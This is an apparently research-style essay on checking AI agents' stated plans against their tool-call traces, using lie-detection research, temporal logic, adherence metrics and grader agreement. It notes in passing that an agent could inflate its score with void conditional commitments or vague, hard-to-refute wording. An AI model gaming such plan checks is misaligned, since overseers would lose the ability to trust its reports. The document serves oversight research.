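### What the trace changes

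Coders of human statements have to infer honesty from the wording, because checking every detail would be slow and often impossible. With an agent, a researcher can check the statements. In the date-parsing example, a coder using the verifiability approach would count six checkable statements in the plan without checking them, so the count would be six whether the agent made the repair in `locale_table.json` or in `parser.py`. A researcher can see in the trace which file the agent edited and score the plan accordingly.

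The poor record on false intentions does not rule out the test for agents, because the test checks details against what the agent did. Counting checkable details works only if accurate and inaccurate accounts read differently, and people's statements about the future mostly don't. If two agents wrote the same plan word for word and only one followed it, their traces would still show which one did.

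The human results are evidence against trusting a plan because it looks specific. A plan with file names, function names and an ordered list of tests may well make a user feel that the agent knows what it is about to do. The research on intentions gives that feeling only weak and inconsistent support when the planner is a person, and there is less reason to rely on it with a language model, which can easily write a specific plan for any task. Asking an agent for specifics when eliciting commitments still makes sense, because a grader can check them.

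The motive for vagueness is one part of the human theory that transfers badly to AI agents. *Lie Detection*, a game-theoretic analysis of the approach, models a speaker who wants an acquittal and an investigator who can spend resources to verify the speaker's statement. More detail makes verification more reliable, and the speaker faces an extra penalty if the statement turns out to be false. Under those conditions, the speaker can benefit from being vague. An agent writing a plan for a bug fix normally has no guilty fact to hide and may face no penalty for a wrong prediction. If its plan is vague, the simplest explanation is that the model doesn't know which file it will need. Concealment is possible, but establishing it requires separate evidence.

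Even with people, a shortage of checkable details is poor evidence of lying. *How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners* points out that most verbal indicators are signs of truthfulness, which truth tellers show more often than liars do. An honest person who spent the afternoon alone may have few checkable details to offer. Likewise, an agent that makes few checkable predictions gives a grader little to test, but that is no reason to think it is hiding something.

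The comparison is also weak because it relies on memory. A truthful suspect remembers the afternoon in question and can recall more details when an interviewer asks, but an agent that has not started its task has no run to remember. The closest equivalent is the files it read before writing the plan, and details taken from those are hardly predictions. Sooniste's questions about planning are hard to transfer for a related reason. When they work, it is because honest people remember making the plan. If the harness has discarded the agent's private reasoning, the model may answer a question about how it made the plan by composing an explanation on the spot, much as the liars in Gothenburg had to.

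Sooniste and colleagues acknowledge a limit that also applies here, which is that people may do routine things, such as driving to work, without any particular planning. An agent that has a standard way of repairing code may likewise have little to report beyond the routine, even when it describes itself correctly.

The information protocol is easier to apply to AI agents, at least as an experiment. A researcher could tell half of the agents, but not the rest, that someone will compare their plan with the record of their tool calls. It is unclear whether the informed agents would include more steps in their plans or limit themselves to safe ones, such as running the test suite. The warning could also make an agent follow its plan more closely if the plan stays in its context while it works, so the comparison would be cleanest if the plan were withheld during the work. CREST, the UK's Centre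 for Research and Evidence on Security Threats, notes in its guide for interviewers that people may be unaware of the ways their movements leave a record. A model may similarly lack the information that the harness logs every call unless somebody provides it.

### Details that are checkable and prove nothing

CREST also warns interviewers about details that check out without supporting the account. If a suspect says that a certain person was at an event, an investigator needs a way to verify that the person was there, because confirming that the person exists does not show that they attended.

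Liars can mix true details into a false story. When Verschuere and colleagues asked participants to highlight what was true in their own statements, liars marked 32% of the text on average. In an airport experiment that Bogaard and colleagues describe, lying passengers named their real destination and invented only the reason for going there. Checking their tickets would have confirmed the destination without exposing the lie.

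A plan can contain the same kind of detail without any intent to mislead. An agent could write that `locale_table.json` exists, that it lists month names, and that the bug concerns French month names. A grader could confirm all of this without learning anything about what the agent will do. Even a prediction about the agent's actions can be nearly uninformative. An agent would open `parser.py` in almost any comparable repair, so confirming that it did is little more useful than confirming that the suspect's friend exists.

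Nahari and Nisin suggest a refinement that could help with plans: grading checkable details by how directly an investigator could follow them up. A suspect who mentions "a friend" has some room to decide later who the friend was, while one who gives a name does not. They expect liars to prefer the vaguer kind of detail, though they offered this as an idea for research and had not yet tested it. An agent that writes "I will look at the relevant module" has the same room, because almost any file it opens could count as relevant. Whatever the reason for the vague wording, the statement is hard to disprove from the trace.

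## Turning a plan into commitments that can fail

A grader can't use a sentence such as "I will look at the relevant module" until someone makes it more specific. A statement counts as a commitment if it names an event that the trace records, specifies when and where the event counts (for instance, "before the first edit" or "in `parser.py`"), and would be refuted by at least one possible trace.

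Decision analysts apply a similar standard, the clarity test, to their forecasts. They imagine a clairvoyant who knows every measurable fact, past and future, but has no judgement. An event is well defined if the clairvoyant could say whether it happened without asking what the words mean. A grader with a trace knows much less, because the trace doesn't show what the agent noticed or understood.

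### Borderline statements

"I will investigate carefully" fails the first condition because nearly every run includes some investigation, and a trace doesn't record care. A grader could replace the sentence with "opens at least three files before the first edit", but then the grader would be making the prediction instead of the agent. It is better to ask the agent what it will do to be careful, and to drop the sentence if the answer is no more specific.

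"I may check the logs" describes an observable event, but it isn't a commitment, because it is true whether or not the agent checks them. The intelligence analyst Sherman Kent wrote about the same problem in 1964, with vague expressions of likelihood in US intelligence estimates. If the agent gives a number, such as a 30% chance, repeated runs can provide evidence against it.

"I will understand the bug before editing" is harder to classify because it has a deadline and could be false, but understanding is not an event in the trace. The nearest observable event is probably the agent running the failing test before it edits anything. If the agent predicts this itself, the prediction counts as a commitment, but a correct prediction shows only that the agent ran the test before editing.

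Oota and colleagues had to make such decisions when they compared plans with runs. Their program removes text that names no action and treats a step without an executable action as unscorable. One of their household plans begins "Look around and identify the location of a pillow". The agent went to the sofa and then to an armchair, where it picked up two pillows, and readers could disagree about whether that was looking around. Researchers should therefore report how many statements they discard, because the hit rate alone makes a plan with one commitment and eleven vague sentences look better than it is.

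### Kinds of commitment

The examples below belong to the date-parsing task.

| Kind | Example | Evidence needed from the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | "I will use the search tool" | At least one call to that tool |
| File | "I will open `parser.py`" | A call that reads this path |
| Subgoal | "I will reproduce the error" | A result that contains the misread date, whichever call produced it |
| Order | "I will run the failing test before I edit" | The positions of both events |
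| Number | "I will run the full suite at most twice" | A count over the whole run |
| Absence | "I will not touch test files" | No call that changes a test file, from the first call to the last |
| Condition | "If the test passes, I will search elsewhere" | A passing result, then a search outside the files already opened |

Tool commitments are the easiest to check but usually the least informative. File commitments require a decision about how exactly the arguments must match. In *MANTRA*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) turned written procedures such as airline policies into automatic checks on agents' calls. They had to discard a few test cases with faults such as a check that required one exact string. Otherwise, their checks compare only the arguments that the rule mentions. This seems right for plans too, because an agent that said it would open `parser.py` did not commit to reading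 particular lines.

An agent can reach a subgoal in many ways, so the grader has to check results instead of tool calls. The agent might reproduce the error by running the failing test or by typing a French date into a Python session, and both would count.

### Conditions that never arise

An agent that says "If the test passes, I will search elsewhere" is preparing for the case where it can't reproduce the bug. If the test fails as expected, we can't observe whether the agent would have searched elsewhere.

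Norouzifar and van der Aalst (2025), in *Discriminative Rule Learning for Outcome-Guided Process Model Discovery*, distinguish three outcomes for rules like this. A trace violates the rule if the condition occurs without the expected behaviour, satisfies it if both occur, and satisfies it "vacuously" if the condition never occurs. When scoring a plan, it makes sense to call this third outcome void and exclude the commitment from the total. Metaculus already does this with conditional forecasts, as described in *Introducing Conditional Pairs*. Users forecast, for example, Alphabet's market value if Bing reaches a 5% market share and also if it doesn't, and the platform scores only the forecast whose condition came true.

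Counting void commitments as hits would inflate the score. Elkoussy and Perez (2026) ran into this problem with *AgentLTL*, a language for writing rules about agents' tool calls. One rule required every file path, identifier and number in an agent's answer to have appeared in some tool's output. When they told Gemma-4-31B to answer only from retrieved evidence or refuse, the share of answers that satisfied the rule rose from 1.6% to 13.1%, but most of the new passes were refusals, which contained nothing to check.

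An agent could likewise fill a plan with instructions for unlikely events. Treating them as void removes the reward for this, and reporting the share of void commitments shows how often it happens. A grader also has to distinguish a void commitment from a related miss. If the agent never runs the failing test, the conditional about its result is void, but C3, the commitment to run the test before the first edit, is a miss.

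Oota and colleagues give a real example of a household plan for heating a tomato and putting it in the garbage can. The plan described one path for a tomato in the fridge and another for a tomato on the countertop. The agent opened the fridge, then went to the countertop and took a tomato there. If one reads the plan as two conditionals, the fridge path is void. The countertop path counts, and it contains a miss, because the agent repeatedly tried to heat the tomato but never reached the garbage can in the 20 actions listed.

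Some conditions arise more than once. In an example from *Explain, Adapt and Retrain* (2023), one trace triggers a rule twice, fulfilling it the first time and violating it the second. By the usual convention, a single violation means the trace breaks the rule. For "Whenever a test fails, I will read the full error message", a grader could instead count the share of failures after which the agent read the message. Either choice is defensible if it is made before the run.

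### Writing order and absence as formulas

Researchers who study business processes have long checked records of orders and payments against rules about sequence. Many use DECLARE, a collection of rule templates, each of which has a definition in linear temporal logic. Formulas in this logic describe what holds at different points in a sequence. For a trace that ends, four operators are enough here:

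- F *a*: *a* happens now or at some later step.
- G *a*: *a* holds at this step and every later one.
- *b* U *a*: *a* happens at some point, and *b* holds at every step before it.
- *b* W *a*: the same, except that *a* may never happen if *b* holds to the end.

*Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (Chiariello, Fionda and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definitions of "response" and "precedence". Response, G(*a* → F *b*), requires *b* to follow whenever *a* occurs. Precedence, ¬*b* W *a*, forbids *b* until *a* has occurred.

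Writing a formula requires choosing between readings that ordinary language leaves open. "I will run the tests after each edit" could mean at some point afterwards, before the next edit, or immediately. Each reading corresponds to a different DECLARE template. Three short sequences from Chiariello and colleagues distinguish the three readings when edits and tests replace the letters in the originals.

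| Trace | Tests at some later point | Tests before the next edit | Tests immediately |
|---|---|---|---|
| edit, edit, edit, test, search | yes | no | no |
| edit, test, edit, search, test | yes | yes | no |
| edit, test, edit, test | yes | yes | yes |

If nobody can ask the agent which it meant, the fairest choice is probably the weakest reading that the words support.

AgentLTL applies this kind of logic to language-model agents. It represents each tool call by its name, arguments, result and position, and has ready-made predicates for whether a tool ran, with what arguments, how often and in what order. A program then checks the finished trace, with no model acting as judge, and reports the weighted share of rules the trace satisfies. Elkoussy and Perez wrote their rules from procedures they gave the agents. In principle, a researcher could also write rules from an agent's own plan, but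 they did not test this.

Let *t* mean "this call runs the failing test" and *e* mean "this call changes a file". C3 then has at least three possible translations. The first is DECLARE's precedence, ¬*e* W *t*. The second replaces W with U, which requires the test to run. The third is AgentLTL's predicate Before, which compares the first occurrences of two tools and is false if either never runs.

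| What the agent does | ¬*e* W *t* | ¬*e* U *t* | Before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the test, then edits | true | true | true |
| Edits, then runs the test | false | false | false |
| Edits, never runs the test | false | false | false |
| Runs the test, never edits | true | true | false |
| Does neither | true | false | false |

The candidates differ only on runs without an edit. The agent said it would run the test, so a run with neither a test nor an edit should count as a miss, and a run with the test but no edit should count as a hit, which favours ¬*e* U *t*.

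Another drawback of Before is that it checks only tool names. Many coding agents search, run tests and do much else through a single shell tool, so any shell command before the first edit would satisfy the rule. AgentLTL lets users define their own predicates for a particular step, and *t* and *e* should be defined this way. The built-in predicates don't work inside ¬*e* U *t* because AgentLTL evaluates them over the whole trace at once, which would lose the order of the steps.

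C5, the commitment to leave test files alone, is simpler. If *m* means "this call changes a test file", the formula is G ¬*m*. AgentLTL can express absence as a count of zero, but requiring zero calls to the editing tool would forbid every edit, including the repair. The rule has to include the path, either with a separate check for each test file or with a user-defined predicate that covers the whole test folder.

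The two commitments also differ in when a grader can settle them. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule one of four states during a run: temporarily satisfied, permanently satisfied, temporarily violated or permanently violated. C3 starts as temporarily violated, and the first test run or edit makes it either permanently satisfied or permanently violated. C5 starts as temporarily satisfied. One edit to a test file permanently violates it, but it can become a hit only when the run ends. C6, the promise to run the full suite after the last edit, can switch between temporarily satisfied and temporarily violated as the agent edits and tests. If the harness stops a run at a call limit, C6 may be a miss only because the agent ran out of calls, so the grading rule should specify how to handle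 runs that end this way.

A rule about the order of calls must also specify whether calls sent in the same step satisfy it. If an agent sends the test run and the edit together, neither clearly came first. In tests by Elkoussy and Perez, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the correct answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of calls. They attribute many such failures, across models, to agents that skipped calls or sent several at once when the procedure required one after another.

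### Checking the list against itself

Once the commitments are written as formulas, a program can check the list for faults before the agent starts. In a ticket-booking example from De Giacomo and colleagues, a customer who has paid must get a ticket, and a customer who cancels must not have one. After a payment and a cancellation, each rule can still be satisfied on its own, but no continuation can satisfy both. Similarly, an agent that commits to adding a new test to an existing test file and to leaving test files alone will miss at least one of those commitments. This is a fault in the plan, but a different one from failing to foresee a step.

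The opposite fault is a commitment that repeats what others already imply. For each of their checks, Anand and colleagues ask a solver for a sequence of calls that fits their model of the procedure and fails only that check. They use this to find checks that are too strict, but the same search could find commitments in a plan that add nothing. If the harness makes an agent read a file before editing it, every trace with an edit to `parser.py` also contains a read of it, so an agent that predicts both should get credit only once.

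A language model could do much of the translation from plan to commitments. NL2LTL, a tool covered in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), already sorts plain-language instructions into DECLARE templates. The evidence on quality is mixed. The system in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) produces verifiable and unambiguous forecasting questions about 96% of the time, but it can choose questions that are easy to state, whereas a translator has to be faithful to somebody else's sentence. Anand and colleagues, whose task was closer to this, tested the model's checks by having it write a separate description of the procedure and automatically comparing the two. Only 285 of 703 generated test cases made it into the final set, though some of the rest might have been kept if there had been a human review.

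Timing seems to be a particular weakness. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) reports a small trial in which ChatGPT translated five ambiguous sentences into 14 formulas. The paper counts 11 of them as valid readings, and the main error was attaching a condition to the wrong time. A person should at least check the timing of every commitment that a model extracts.

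### Three ways to ask for a plan

The simplest approach is to ask the agent for a free description: "Say how you will do this task." The agent chooses what to mention, so the prompt doesn't suggest the details it names. C4, the forecast that the repair will go in `locale_table.json`, is more impressive because nobody asked about that file. But free descriptions are hard to compare, because one agent may make six commitments and another two.

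With a fixed questionnaire, every agent answers the same questions, such as which file it will edit, what it will do before the first edit, and how many times it will run the tests, so hit rates are based on the same items. But the questions can put steps into the plan. An agent that had not planned to run the failing test may well say yes to "Will you run the failing test before editing?", and if the exchange stays in its context, it may then run the test.

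No published study seems to compare these formats for agents' plans. The nearest evidence comes from Oota and colleagues, who had models choose one of four planning styles, with or without examples of tasks matched to styles. Adding examples raised task success by 0.4 to 16 percentage points. They calculated success from runs they had already made under every style, so the gain came entirely from changes in the models' choices. The wording of a request can evidently change a declared plan, at least when the model chooses from a list.

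Open questions such as "What will you do before the first edit?" give the agent fewer hints about what to answer than yes-or-no questions do. If yes-or-no items are necessary, some should name plausible steps that agents rarely take, such as reading the changelog, to catch an agent that agrees to everything. An option to answer "I don't know yet" lets an agent with a partial plan avoid guessing. A researcher could also put the blank questionnaire in some agents' context while they do the task, to see whether the questions alone change their steps.

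After the agent freely describes its plan, an interviewer might ask about details it did not volunteer, such as which function in `parser.py` it expects to read or what it will do if the failing test passes. These follow-up questions are a compromise, and they resemble the unanticipated questions in research on false intentions. They draw out commitments that the agent could have made but didn't. However, they differ from one agent to the next, and an interviewer who knows the solution can give it away just by asking about the locale table. The interviewer should therefore not know the solution, and should ask only about things the plan already mentions.

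For most purposes, it is probably best to start with a free description, then ask follow-up questions, and give the questionnaire last, scoring each separately. In this order, the later answers can't affect what the agent volunteered at the start.

### Fixing the commitments before the run

A vague sentence gives a grader who has seen the trace too much freedom. Suppose "I will look at the relevant module" has three reasonable readings, each of which independently comes true in half of all runs. A grader who picks one reading in advance will record a hit in 50% of runs. A grader who reads the trace first and picks whichever reading fits will record a hit in 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of runs, even if the grader is honest and the agent's predictions are no better.

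Even careful people can disagree about whether a prediction came true once the outcome is known. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling cultured meat. By late 2021 it was unclear what "regularly sell" and "restaurant" meant, and an arbiter had to settle the bet. Similar disagreements arise over plans. Oota and colleagues found that two people judging whether 100 household runs had kept to the declared plan agreed on 71. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.35.

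The frozen record should contain the exact text of the plan, the list of commitments, the statements the extractor rejected, and a rule for grading each commitment, including when it is void. It should include the rejected statements because anyone who could reject statements later would be tempted to reject the misses. For each commitment, the extractor can also write two short invented traces, one that would be a hit and one that would be a miss. If the extractor can't write the miss, the statement fails the third condition and isn't a commitment.

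Elkoussy and Perez fix their rules before the run and count this as a limitation, because a sensible procedure may have to change when a tool returns something unexpected. That is a fair concern for a system that blocks calls or trains agents, but in a test of foresight, the original list of predictions must not change. A researcher can ask for a new plan partway through and score it separately, using only the calls that come after it.

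## Deciding whether a commitment was kept

After a run, the grader has a frozen list of commitments and a trace that may contain hundreds of calls. The grader restates the trace in the same terms as the list, matches commitments to actions, and counts the matches. Researchers have done each step in several ways, and the choice of method can change the score substantially.

### Putting the trace into the plan's terms

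Plans and traces rarely use the same words. In one of the household runs that Oota and colleagues collected, the agent planned to take a mug from the countertop, clean it and put it in the coffee machine. In the trace, the agent visited two countertops, cleaned the mug at "sinkbasin 1" and used the action "move" where the plan had "put". A grader has to treat "sink" and "sinkbasin 1" as the same place, accept "move" for "put", and ignore the extra countertop.

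Liu and colleagues wrote a program that sorts a coding agent's calls into the four phases of their standard plan. Looking at files and folders counts as navigation, and changing the application's code counts as patching. Creating and running a new test counts as reproduction if the agent has not yet changed the code, and as validation if it has. When an agent runs Python code straight from the shell, the program searches that code for signs of a test, such as assertions. Running tests that were already in the repository is not part of the plan.

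That last rule suits a plan that asks for new tests, but it would misgrade the agent in the date-parsing example, where the failing test and the full test suite are already in the repository. If the agent reads the code, runs the failing test, edits `parser.py` and runs the suite, the program would record only navigation and patching. A researcher should therefore build the mapping from the frozen commitments instead of borrowing one made for a different plan.

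The mapping must also specify whether attempting an action is enough to keep a commitment. Oota and colleagues match a step to an action whether or not the action worked, and assess its success separately. In one of their runs, the agent tried to "put" a pepper shaker in a drawer and then to "move" it there, probably because the environment had not accepted the first command. If an agent says "I will run the failing test" and the attempt crashes because the test software is missing, the commitment could reasonably be scored as kept or broken. "I will reproduce the error" is kept only if the error appears.

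### Coverage, order and unpredicted steps

Liu and colleagues score a run with three formulas. Let Φ be the set of phases in the plan, *m* the number of them, and *S* the set of phases that occur in the trace. Phase compliance measures coverage, the share of planned phases that occur at all:

phase compliance = |Φ ∩ *S*| / |Φ|.

For order, let *i*ₖ be the position in the trace where the *k*-th planned phase first occurs. The score uses the longest increasing subsequence (LIS), which is the longest list of rising numbers that one can get by deleting some positions and keeping the rest in sequence:

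order compliance = LIS(*i*₁, …, *i*ₘ) / *m*.

Phase fidelity falls when the agent does kinds of things that the plan did not include:

phase fidelity = |Φ| / |Φ ∪ *S*|.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the three, which is the cube root of their product.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent had to navigate, reproduce, patch and validate, in that order, but it started by writing a test to reproduce the bug. The four phases first occurred at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. At most three of these steps are in increasing order (for example, 1, 8 and 10), so order compliance is 3/4. Every phase occurred, so phase compliance is 1.

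Another agent navigated, patched the code and submitted its work. Its phase compliance is 2/4, and its order compliance is also 2/4, even though it did the two phases in the right order. Skipping a phase lowers both scores because *m* still counts the missing phases, so order compliance can never exceed phase compliance. (For DeepSeek-V3, on issues it solved when the plan had no validation phase, the paper's figures are 0.77 for order compliance and 0.72 for phase compliance, so at least one must be wrong.) To measure order separately from omission, a researcher can divide by the number of planned phases that occurred. This agent would then score 2/2 on order.

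The definitions of the phases also limit what the order score can detect. A new test counts as reproduction only before the first patch and as validation only after it. Reproduction, patching and validation therefore always come in the planned order if they occur, so under the standard plan only navigation can be out of place. A plan test should define events, such as "runs the failing test", without reference to their position, and then check the position.

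First occurrences don't suit every commitment either. C6, running the full suite after the last edit, needs its own temporal formula.

*Exact match* and *common subsequence* are alternatives for plans that list specific actions. *HELP* (2025), which presents a planner for household tasks, uses three measures of this type to compare a generated plan with a reference plan. These measures can also compare a plan with a trace. Suppose the date-parsing agent predicts the actions on the left and takes those on the right.

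| Predicted | Taken |
|---|---|
| Search the repository | Search the repository |
| Open `parser.py` | Open `parser.py` |
| | Open `locale_table.json` |
| Run the failing test | Run the failing test |
| Edit `locale_table.json` | Edit `parser.py` |
| Run the full suite | Run the full suite |

Exact match gives zero because the two lists differ. The longest unbroken block they share has two actions, the search and the opening of `parser.py`. The longest common subsequence, which allows gaps, contains four of the five predicted actions. This last measure seems the fairest of the three for a plan description, because an agent that says it will run a test can do other things first without breaking its commitment. But it gives an edit to the wrong file no more weight than any other mismatch.

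Unpredicted steps are harder to score. Phase fidelity counts kinds of action, so an agent gets 4/5 whether it runs the repository's existing tests once or fifty times. Oota and colleagues ignore extra actions altogether. This is closer to how plans work, because leaving out a step does not make a partial plan false. Still, a user who approves a plan may care a lot about an edit it never mentioned. A sensible compromise is to report separately how many of the actions with lasting effects, such as edits, deletions and sent messages, the plan predicted. In the example above, five of the plan's six commitments were hits, but it did not predict the agent's only edit.

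### How often agents carried out their whole plans

The study by Oota and colleagues is the largest published comparison of agents' own plans with their actions that bears directly on this test. It covers three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) on 134 household tasks from ALFWorld, 1,341 web tasks from Mind2Web, 204 web tasks from WebArena and 500 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. The agent had its own plan in context, as in the kept arm of the three-arm design, but was free to depart from it.

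The matching program looked for the best assignment of actions to plan steps that kept the steps in order. A simpler, greedy matcher would pair each step with the first action that fits. If the plan is A, B, C and the agent does B, C, A, the greedy matcher pairs A with the last action, and no actions remain for B and C. The best assignment leaves A unmatched and matches the other two. The choice of matcher can therefore change partial credit, but not the verdict that Oota and colleagues report, which requires a match for every scorable step.

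The table gives the percentage of runs that passed, averaged over three repetitions.

| Benchmark | Model | Average steps in plan | All plans | Plans of 4–5 steps | Plans of 6–7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 6.2 | 27.4 | 36.7 | 21.4 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 6.1 | 23.7 | 36.5 | 9.5 |
| | Gemma-4 | 7.6 | 21.5 | 49.6 | 4.8 |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4 | 4.8 | 44.6 | 39.2 | 31.2 |
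| | Qwen3.6 | 4.8 | 36.1 | 31.5 | 17.9 |
| | Gemma-4 | 5.7 | 28.2 | 24.8 | 13.4 |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek-V4 | 4.6 | 25.4 | 25.6 | 15.5 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 4.8 | 23.5 | 22.3 | 13.6 |
| | Gemma-4 | 5.6 | 12.1 | 13.3 | 4.1 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 5.1 | 67.9 | 68.7 | 64.1 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 6.7 | 42.2 | 59.1 | 39.7 |
| | Gemma-4 | 5.6 | 61.4 | 65.9 | 53.9 |

These figures come from the paper's detailed results, which differ from its prose in two places. The abstract gives a range of 22–45% for the first three benchmarks, which leaves out Gemma-4's 12.1% on software repair. For WebArena, the text reports pass rates of 65.6–69.1% and plans averaging fewer than four steps, but the detailed results show 42.2–67.9% and plans of five to seven steps.

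Outside WebArena, in most runs the agent did not carry out the whole plan in order, even when it could see the plan. But we can infer little from this about how many steps an agent typically gets right.

### Why long plans do badly

If each step independently has the same chance *p* of a match, a plan with *n* steps passes with probability *pⁿ*. At *p* = 0.9, a three-step plan passes 73% of the time and a ten-step plan 35% of the time, although the agent is equally reliable at each step.

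A rough calculation shows how much of the decline in the table this could explain. On Mind2Web, Qwen3.6 passed on 31.5% of its four- and five-step plans. Taking 4.5 steps as typical gives *p* = 0.315^(1/4.5) ≈ 0.77. This predicts a pass rate of 0.77^6.5, or about 19%, for plans of six or seven steps, against 17.9% observed, and about 10% for plans of eight to ten steps, against 8.6% observed. So on these tasks the agent seems to have been about as reliable per step on long plans as on short ones, and the falling pass rate mostly reflects the scoring method.

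The same calculation fails on the household tasks. Qwen3.6 passed with 36.5% of its plans of four or five steps, which implies a success rate of about 0.80 per step. That predicts a pass rate of about 23% for plans of six or seven steps, but only 9.5% passed. Each step of the longer plans must have been harder to follow, perhaps because those plans belonged to harder tasks. The limit of 24 actions per run may also have cut some of them short. Both calculations ignore the spread of lengths within each group and treat steps as independent, although an agent that never finds the mug can't clean it.

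Plan length can also distort comparisons between models. Gemma-4 has the lowest overall score on the household tasks, partly because it wrote longer plans. On plans of four or five steps, it passed more often than the other two models. An all-or-nothing score would reward it for writing less, but a user who has to approve the plan would want it to write more.

Oota and colleagues also conclude that agents have particular trouble with hierarchical plans, which break a task into subgoals and then into smaller steps. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 carried out 57% of its sequential plans, which averaged 4.1 steps, and 14.5% of its hierarchical plans, which averaged 9.8. The rough calculation gives about 0.87 per step for the sequential plans and 0.82 for the hierarchical ones, so most of the gap could come from plan length.

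Partial credit avoids much of this problem. Oota and colleagues report both partial and all-or-nothing scores for a different condition, in which a program made the agent attempt the steps of its plan one by one. On the household tasks, DeepSeek-V4 completed 87% of the steps in its fixed plans, but the whole plan on only 59% of tasks. With hierarchical plans on Mind2Web, it completed 54% of the steps and about 1% of the plans. A test of plan descriptions should use the share of commitments that were hits as its main score and report the order score alongside it. An all-or-nothing score is useful mainly when one broken step would make the whole plan unacceptable.

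### How far graders agree

Two graders can agree often simply because both give the same verdict most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ is the share one would expect if each grader kept to their own overall rate of "yes" and "no" but gave the verdicts at random, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

A kappa of 0 means that the graders agree no more often than chance would produce.

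The two people who checked household runs for Oota and colleagues agreed 71% of the time, with a kappa of 0.35. These figures imply that the agreement expected by chance was *p*ₑ = (0.71 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) ≈ 0.55, about what two people would reach if each answered "yes" to a random third of the runs. The graders exceeded chance by 16 percentage points out of a possible 45.

The matching program's kappa was 0.31 with one grader and 0.34 with the other. Oota and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the program is about as good as a person. They also infer that it has no systematic bias, but agreement with two people who often disagree with each other can't show that the program is right. With 100 runs, the standard error of kappa is about 0.1, so a moderate bias could easily go unnoticed. The check also covered only household tasks, and the matching rules differ for each benchmark,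 so the low figures for software repair have had no human check.

Liu and colleagues, by contrast, report a kappa of 0.99 for their phase labels. They used Fleiss' kappa, which is related to Cohen's but allows more than two graders, because they compared two people and the program together. The two kappas measure agreement on different questions. Liu and colleagues asked what kind of action a single call was, and they chose clear cases. They took the first action of each phase from each of 80 runs, for a total of 320 actions. That total implies that every sampled run contained all four phases, although many of their runs skipped at least one. The sample also left out the miscellaneous actions that are hardest to classify.

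Judging a whole plan is harder than judging a single step, partly because small disagreements add up. If two graders agree on 95% of single steps, and their disagreements are independent, they agree on every step of a six-step plan only 74% of the time. Vague wording also makes judging harder, as in the plan that began with looking around for a pillow.

Annotators seem to agree much more when items are better specified. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate a computer through its screen. A model split 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals, people corrected them, and annotators then labelled every step of the agents' runs. Kappa between an annotator and a reviewer was 0.99 for which subgoal a step was aimed at, 0.94 for whether the step completed it, and 0.85 for whether the subgoal was feasible at that point. Agreement may be lower in a plan test, because these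 subgoals did not come from agents' own plans and the annotators had training and feedback. But the result suggests that the low agreement on household plans came more from vague steps and all-or-nothing verdicts than from difficulty in reading traces.

Kappa falls when one answer is much more common than the other, which is a drawback for plan scores. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, an automated judge classified 86% of the individual criteria correctly, but its kappa was only 0.69, partly because 67% of the criteria were satisfied. The effect is stronger for routine commitments such as C1, opening `parser.py`, which comes true in 95% of comparable runs. If two graders each record that rate, chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² ≈ 0.91, and 95% agreement gives a kappa of only about 0.47. Researchers should report raw agreement next to kappa, preferably separately for each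 kind of commitment.

### Rules and model judges

A fixed rule can check whether the agent edited `locale_table.json`. It will work poorly on "I will work out which module handles month names", even after an extractor has turned that into a subgoal with a visible result. A language model can read the trace and decide whether the agent kept the commitment, but it can misread the trace. Liu and colleagues avoided model judges because they considered them costly and potentially unstable.

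*What Is Your Agent's GPA?* contains the most detailed test of a model judge for this purpose. Its Goal-Plan-Action framework uses separate judges for different faults, such as a poor plan, the wrong tool, or a departure from the plan. The judge for plan adherence finds the plan in the trace, lists the deviations and gives a score from 0 to 3. Its instructions forbid it to use the agent's later actions to fill gaps in the plan, which is a good precaution against interpreting the plan in light of the outcome.

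The researchers ran the judges on Claude Sonnet 4 and tested them on research-agent traces in which experts had already marked the errors. The 59 test traces contained 65 marked errors that involved departing from a plan, and the adherence judge caught 89% of them. But its precision was 0.52, so about half of the problems it flagged matched an error the experts had marked. The researchers say the experts missed some real errors, which would make the true precision higher, but they don't estimate by how much. On overall scores, the judge's kappa with human graders was 0.77. Repeated runs of the judge on the same traces also agreed well, scoring 0.83 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 1 is perfect agreement.

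This weakens the complaint about instability, and cost is also less of an obstacle than it was. Wang and colleagues paid about $10 to $250 to have a model judge all 305 of their tasks, depending on the model and how long it reasoned. Their annotators needed 5 to 20 hours for each task.

The same experiment shows where a model judge is reliable. Wang and colleagues scored judges with macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and gives "yes" and "no" equal weight. The table compares people with GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting.

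| Question about a step | People | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is it aimed at? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |
| Does it make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |

The judge was nearly as good as people at recognising what an agent was doing and whether it had finished. It was much worse at deciding whether something was possible, marking only 5.1% of cases as infeasible when people marked 15.3%. In a plan test, a model judge could therefore grade a commitment such as "reproduces the error", but a person should decide whether a missed step had become impossible.

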